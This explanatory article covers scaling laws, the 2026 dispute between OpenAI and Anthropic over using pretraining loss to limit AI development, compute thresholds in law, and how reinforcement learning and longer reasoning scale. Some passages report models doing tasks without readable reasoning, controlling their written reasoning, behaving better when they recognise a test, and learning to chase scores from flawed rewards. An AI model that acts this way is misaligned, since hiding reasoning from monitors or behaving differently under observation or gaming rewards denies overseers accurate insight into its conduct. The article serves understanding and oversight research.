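Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token, but users want to know whether it can solve an equation or repair a program. Among models from the same developer, a much lower loss has usually come with greater ability. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which abilities a model has. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how loss relates to ability. The question became a practical one in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to limit AI development.

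### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks that small models failed completely and larger ones could do. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a stricter definition than Stanford's. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

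If abilities appear this way, a smooth scaling law for loss predicts them poorly. A developer could train a slightly larger model, measure the small drop in loss the developer expected, and find that the model could do something dangerous that no earlier model could.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford University, replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the correct answer is 30 tokens long, and the grader gives a point only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰. Since p = e⁻ᴸ, where L is the model's loss on each token, the expected score is e⁻³⁰ᴸ.

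The table applies this to a loss that falls smoothly with model size. Assuming a floor of zero and plentiful data, the refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, means that each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.45.

| Parameters (relative) | Loss on the answer | Probability of each correct token | Chance that all 30 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.00003% |
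| 1 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 55% |

The loss and the probability per token change gradually, but a chart of the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 200-question test about four times in five, and so appear to have no ability.

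Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option as the most probable. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

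Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and they reported that on several tasks the loss improved even while the score stayed near zero.

The scoring explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but abilities are still hard to forecast. Computer code with one wrong token may not run, so the sudden rise in the last column is real for the person using the code. To predict that rise, a researcher would have to track the right per-token probability on the right task, which is hard for an ability nobody has thought to test. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned each of 500 subtasks abruptly while their average loss fell smoothly.

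### Plotting abilities against loss

Much of the early evidence came from plots of abilities against the number of parameters or the training compute. Such plots can be misleading. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, after training with the same amount of compute, so plotting the two models' scores against their size would make larger models look worse.

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University plotted models' test scores against their loss instead. They trained models of several sizes and tested copies saved at intermediate points in training. Copies with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then rose.

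They then repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers are from the truth, and still found the threshold. This is evidence against the view that all emergence is an artefact of harsh scoring. However, it shows only that a threshold exists on those tests, and nobody knew where it was until the models had crossed it.

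In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts loss into an average error rate over many tests, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The formula predicted the average error of larger runs well, but its forecasts for individual tests were less reliable. That would make sense if models improve on different tests at different points and these differences average out.

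Both studies examined base models. Loss and ability are most closely linked in these models because they have had no later training, which can change one without the other.

### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and linked particular abilities to particular levels of loss.

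| Loss on OpenAI's internal code | Models | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Models from 2026 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model from 2026 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

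The mathematical results are Pachocki's best example of a threshold. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another. This leads him to think that deep learning research could change just as suddenly, partly because its researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

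Pachocki acknowledges that he matched abilities to losses after the event, and writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, went further in a reaction that thezvi collected, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it proves the lower loss caused the abilities, because nearly everything about the models improves over time.

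Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had very similar pretraining losses, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

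The choice of test text also matters. Pachocki reported losses on OpenAI's own code because the company relies on that measure most, but he warns that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Thezvi also cautions that the held-out text is a small sample and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the losses.

### Anthropic's reply

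Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic's Claude models, along with a score for the models' ability. The score is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model.

An index of this kind compares models that took different sets of tests. Suppose an old model scored 90 percent on an easy test and 30 percent on a harder one, while a new model scored 90 percent on the harder test and 40 percent on a very hard one. The harder test links the two models. Item response theory, a statistical method, uses many such overlaps to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores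 is meaningful.

According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect Anthropic's benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's charts:

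| Model | Loss (each developer's own measure) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| *Anthropic* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
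| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, but their scores span 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. Most of the difference comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. The three Claude Sonnet models also have the same loss, but their scores span 10.5 points.

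GPT-4.5 breaks the pattern in the other direction. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points worse. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither of those two models went through the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. So a lower loss did help when the later training was similar. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

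The Claude models from 2026 support that reading. Seven of them have both figures, and in 20 of the 21 possible pairs the model with the lower loss also has the higher score. The exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. These pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because the later models probably benefited from better reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining.

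机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, which biases comparisons between the two companies' scores. The most important cases in Kaplan's argument compare models from the same developer, so this bias does not affect them.

### Why the two curves cannot share an axis

Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's chart, less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's chart. That doesn't make Claude 1 the better model, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. According to Faisal, Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

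The choice of text alone could explain a large gap in loss, because some text is much more predictable than other text. Boilerplate code, for example, repeats the same phrases in file after file. The tokenizer also affects the loss, as the chocolate example showed.

Converting to *bits per byte* removes the effect of the tokenizer. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, about one English letter. In that example, the total loss on the words "really like chocolate" was 6.21, which is 6.21 / 0.693 = 8.96 bits. The three words and the spaces before them take up 22 bytes however the tokenizer divides them, so the loss is 0.41 bits per byte.

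Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the base version of its model MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces, he says the numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's evaluation set with permission and the two companies use the same tokenizer. The comparison may still be slightly unfair to Microsoft, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI's models trained on other parts of that code, they have already learned its conventions.

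Suleyman described this access as a special case and suggested that companies will need shared test sets and bits per byte to compare models more widely. A shared test set has to stay out of every developer's training data, because a model trained on it will have a misleadingly low loss.

### A limit on development based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to propose a rule. In the OpenAI post, he asks developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of having a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

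He argues for using loss because, if new abilities mainly emerge from better pretraining and nobody can predict which ones, tests of known abilities will miss them. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. GPT-4 already scored close to the maximum on the ones that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss has remained informative. A developer can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning makes the model's abilities usable.

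Pachocki is also worried about speed, because he thinks that AI systems could produce a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027 and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. The limit would also have to come soon to matter. 机器之心 reports that in November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. That is about halfway between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and the top of the 0.68–0.70 range, where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities.

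Of the weaknesses Pachocki lists, the unknown floor is the biggest problem for a series of limits. He expects that as the loss approaches the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability. Limits spaced evenly in loss would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability from one checkpoint to the next.

Kaplan, who agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, thinks that loss is an excellent research tool but a bad basis for a limit. His most direct objection is that, by the figures in the table, a limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

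He also expects the measure to become less reliable once it is a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A developer close to the limit could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, training the model to do something other than predict the next token, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes would do the developer little harm, because customers do not pay for a low loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

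The learning-rate example is plausible because lowering the rate during training reduced the loss in experiments on the Chinchilla law. A developer who skipped the final reduction would report a higher loss for much the same model. Precise rules for measuring loss could remove that difference, but they would have to hold constant the training schedule, the objective and the test text, which companies change all the time.

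Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier than pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly in other ways. Developers could also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

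As evidence, Kaplan published scores from an automated audit that looks for misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models, all post-trained in the same batch. Lower scores are better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* lists the scores from smallest model to largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four models are too few to establish much. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved well under observation. The audit also compares larger and smaller base models, whereas a direct test of the objection would compare light and heavy reinforcement learning on the same base model.

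The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that better pretraining can make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read. It has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat less legible. Kaplan concedes the point and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that monitors can improve along with the models they watch, though nobody has shown that they improve as fast.

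Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a score for ability after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee
- a waiting period after each new leading model is trained, before the company uses it for research on more capable models

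Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators.

The two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements" and listed reinforcement learning among the things that loss misses, so Kaplan's first objection counts only against a limit on loss alone. They disagree about how much weight loss should have. A capability index would have correctly ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but a developer can calculate it only once the model is finished, and it can include only abilities that someone has written a test for. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to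 train. The same concern would apply to most limits on training, including some that Anthropic supports.

### Compute thresholds in law

Current laws use training compute, not loss or benchmark scores, to decide which models need special scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before a run starts and cannot change it by choosing a different test.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and requires its developer to publish information about its risks and report critical safety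 incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model reaches the European threshold at about 290 billion parameters and the American one at about 910 billion.

McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. They included models that were among the most capable in the world at their release. Under the Californian definition, a model below this threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. McCandlish's figure is plausible given the rough estimates that Reiner Pope and Dwarkesh Patel discussed for a leading model. Training a model with about 100 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold.

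A model's total compute depends on what one counts. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European law also mentions compute used to generate synthetic data, which could be large for a company that relies heavily on such data. A model's total might therefore be higher under the European rules than the figure its developer would quote for the training run.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he says has contributed more to recent gains in ability than compute has. He believes a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

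Loss reflects these gains in efficiency, because a better method lowers the loss at the same compute. For this reason Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute, though perhaps still not the right one.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would bring more models under the law, but the threshold would still go out of date. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, six years of better data and better designs together had the same effect as using about 44 times as much compute. If large models improved at the same rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset less than four years of progress.

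## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also scale predictably?

Since 2024, developers have scaled up reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses for each answer, in addition to pretraining. Models use the extra compute per answer mostly to write out a long chain of reasoning first. Pretraining loss captures neither kind of scaling, which is why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 can have nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Researchers therefore plot the share of test problems a model solves against the logarithm of the compute. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so every such curve must eventually flatten. Researchers disagree about how steep the curves are before then and how well the early part of a curve predicts the rest.

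### The curve for reinforcement learning

In a typical RL run on mathematics, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The model learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, because no answer did better than the others.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how this scales. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) For comparison, the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Most of the team's runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the *pass rate*, the average share of correct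 answers, as training went on. The formula they fitted is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The table uses invented values: a start of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, M = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
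|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.24 | |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The middle of the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, and then the gains nearly stop.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate at 45,000. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceilings agreed to within about 0.02.

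The same model can have different ceilings under different training recipes. In an early version of the recipe, storing the last layer's numbers more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. A developer who compares recipes in short runs can therefore pick the wrong one, which the fitted curve is meant to prevent. But the curve only works for stable recipes, and some of the alternatives the team tested broke down in longer runs.

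Later work shows that it is hard to predict when a curve will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line to 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were accurate on mathematics tests and less accurate on coding and planning.

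Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows only the straight part of the curve. It reports that the model's success rate on its training problems grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that accuracy on unseen problems also rose smoothly. A company's chart of its own successful run is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand and then checked.

The longest successful forecasts come from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained game-playing programs and forecast their performance at up to 100 times the compute. They could not forecast the raw game score, because it jumps when a program learns something the game rewards heavily. Instead they compared every pair of programs on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the wins into Elo ratings,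 the system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, so a program would beat one trained with a tenth of its compute nearly four times out of five. However, in one game the best model size briefly shrank as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

### What longer thinking buys

Charlie Snell and colleagues published the best-known early study of giving a model more compute when it answers a question in August 2024. They gave a model extra compute on mathematics problems, either to write many answers and choose among them with a trained checker, or to revise its own answer repeatedly. When they matched the method to the difficulty of the question, they needed as little as a quarter of the compute to get the same accuracy as choosing the best of many answers. On problems that the small model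 could sometimes solve, the extra compute could help more than using a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems it helped very little.

OpenAI announced o1 a month later, with two plots of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One showed accuracy against RL compute and the other against compute used in answering. In both, the points lay close to a straight line with compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out that each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. On his reading, using 100 times more compute in answering raised accuracy from about 20 to about 80 percent. He found similar slopes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on a puzzle test, although some models level off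 below 80 percent.

As models use more compute per question, their accuracy levels off sooner on easier tests. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models. On easier mathematics, their accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, while on AIME and graduate-level science questions it kept improving with much more compute. If a problem was too far beyond a model's ability, the model could not solve it however long it reasoned.

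Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion parameters were most accurate on AIME at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and did worse with more. The test had only 60 problems, each worth 1.7 percentage points, so the exact peak is uncertain.

Newer models still gain from thinking longer, but the gain varies by model and by type of question. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, scored models at each of their thinking settings. For the models that gained most, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moving from the low to the high setting added 0.6 to 0.9 logits, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly to between 65 and 71 percent. Across all the models, moving from low to medium helped more than twice as much on spatial questions as on the category that gained least.

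The number of reasoning tokens a task needs grows faster than the time a person takes to do it. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 15 times as many tokens. At that rate, a task that takes 100 times as long needs about 225 times as many.

This makes a single test score hard to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) describes a common practice of giving a model enough budget for its score to level off, then reporting that score. This does not work when scores keep rising at high levels of spending. In that case, a score means little unless the tester also reports the cost.

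### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord's essay compares the two panels of the o1 chart. In the RL panel, accuracy rises from about 33 to 66 percent as compute increases a hundredfold, roughly half the slope of the thinking panel. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. By this measure, a developer needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

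He then extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as 1,000 times more computation at the time of use. Getting the same improvement from RL would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still inexpensive at first because it started from so little compute. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only 9 percent. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the two were equal by July 2025. Ord concludes that inexpensive RL scaling is nearly over, and that most of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning,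 which users pay for on every question.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the size of the gap and how long the costs last. The slopes come from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and better training recipes can change them. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If o1's RL curve had been twice as steep, the 10,000-fold increase would have been 100-fold.

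Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27 percent took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December, at about a third of the cost. The decline may slow, since models below a certain size probably cannot do general work.

Another objection concerns Ord's explanation for the poor returns, which is that a model can learn far less per token from RL than from pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that each pretraining token offers up to 16 bits of information at first and a few bits later, while an RL answer thousands of tokens long may earn only a verdict of right or wrong, which is at most one bit. But in the comments on *How well does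 RL scale?*, a reader whom Ord addresses as Jacob pointed out that a constant inefficiency would only shift the curve along the axis. The inefficiency has to grow during training to make the curve shallower.

Longer answers could have that effect. In DeepSeek's R1 training, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps and the slope halves. Developers can limit this by controlling answer length. Jacob guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, not a million times more. Ord agreed that information alone could not explain the gap.

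The commenters also objected that a model with more RL can solve problems that the earlier model could not solve with any amount of reasoning. Epoch AI makes the same point. Ord does not deny it, but he claims that the new abilities still make every use more expensive.

Ord expected compute to contribute less to AI progress from then on. Six months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. This counts against a general slowdown but does not settle the argument about slopes, because better recipes and longer thinking could have sped up progress without any improvement in the returns to RL compute.

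### When thinking can replace a larger model

A model with a 1 in 100 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is 1 in 100,000, that figure falls to 0.1 percent. Extra attempts are useful only when the model already has a reasonable chance of success and there is a way to identify the right answer. This is consistent with what Snell and colleagues found on easy and hard problems. A single long chain of reasoning can do more than repeated attempts because the model can build on earlier steps and correct them, but it too stops helping when the model lacks the knowledge to make progress.

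Longer thinking is also an expensive substitute for pretraining when a model answers many questions. By Ord's exchange rate, a developer can match 100 times more pretraining compute with 1,000 times more computation per answer. Under the Chinchilla law, the extra pretraining would produce a model about ten times larger, which costs about ten times as much per token to run. Each answer from the larger model would then cost about a hundredth as much as one from the original model thinking longer. It therefore makes sense to spend more on training when a model will be heavily used, which is also why developers over-train small models, and to use longer thinking for rare, difficult questions.

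RL partly works by helping models solve on the first attempt problems they could already solve after many attempts. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL on 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The trained model also used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.24 before RL. There were exceptions, such as a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, where RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

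The most careful study of how to divide compute between pretraining and RL uses chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C₀)

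where R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the result at the reference amount of RL, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

Lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and the relationship grew stronger as RL compute increased, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. A slope measured on one base model, such as the one Ord read from the o1 chart, may therefore differ for a better base model.

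The best share of compute for RL rose with the budget. For models with 20 million parameters, it went from 5 to 32 percent. Starting RL too early, on a weakly pretrained model, gave poor results. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla figure. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematics, but they did not test the best split between pretraining and RL there. Their budgets were also far smaller than those of commercial models, where RL may already use as much compute as pretraining.

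### When a higher reward makes a model worse

RL improves whatever the reward measures, which is not always what the developer wants. For tasks that a program cannot check, such as writing a helpful reply, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which replies people prefer. Its reward is only a proxy for quality, and a model trained hard enough will learn to produce replies that the reward model scores too highly.

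In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect measure of quality. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

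Their law for RL is

true quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

where quality is the gain since the start of RL and d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. (More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain changes as follows.

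| Distance from the starting model | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −0.6 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The peak therefore always comes at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of that distance. When the team instead generated many replies and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain followed d × (α − β × d), which peaks halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero.

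The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early. These results come from using a model in place of people, so the law describes how one model exploits another's errors. Human preferences might give different constants.

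A program that checks mathematical answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model, but training against it can still raise the reward without improving the model's broader abilities. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems like those in training kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics sometimes made a model worse at other subjects. An RL scaling law fitted only to the reward, or to problems like those in training, would have predicted steady progress in such cases.

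### How these laws compare with pretraining laws

GPT-3 followed the pretraining law for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments. For language models trained with RL, the forecasts by Khatri's and Cheng's teams reached only two to three times the compute used to fit them. Such forecasts have worked well for mathematics and can help a developer decide whether to continue a run. They give little information about a run 100 times larger, because the fitted ceiling depends on the training recipe and may not be apparent early in a run.

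RL also has no equivalent of the exponents that different laboratories have measured for pretraining. A ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. As a rough rule, 100 times more thinking time often takes a model from 20 to 80 percent on a reasoning test, but the rule cannot be used to predict which tests a model will stall on.

There is stronger evidence that pretraining affects the later stages. Shen and colleagues found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after the same amount of RL in both chess and mathematics. Kaplan's charts for the 2026 Claude models show nearly the same ordering at a far larger scale.

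## How well do scaling laws forecast AI progress?

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute. Forecasters usually want to know what AI will be able to do by a certain year, which also requires estimating how much developers will spend, how much compute that money will buy, how much more efficiently they will use it, and which abilities will come with a lower loss. The largest errors have come from these additional estimates.

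### From money to ability

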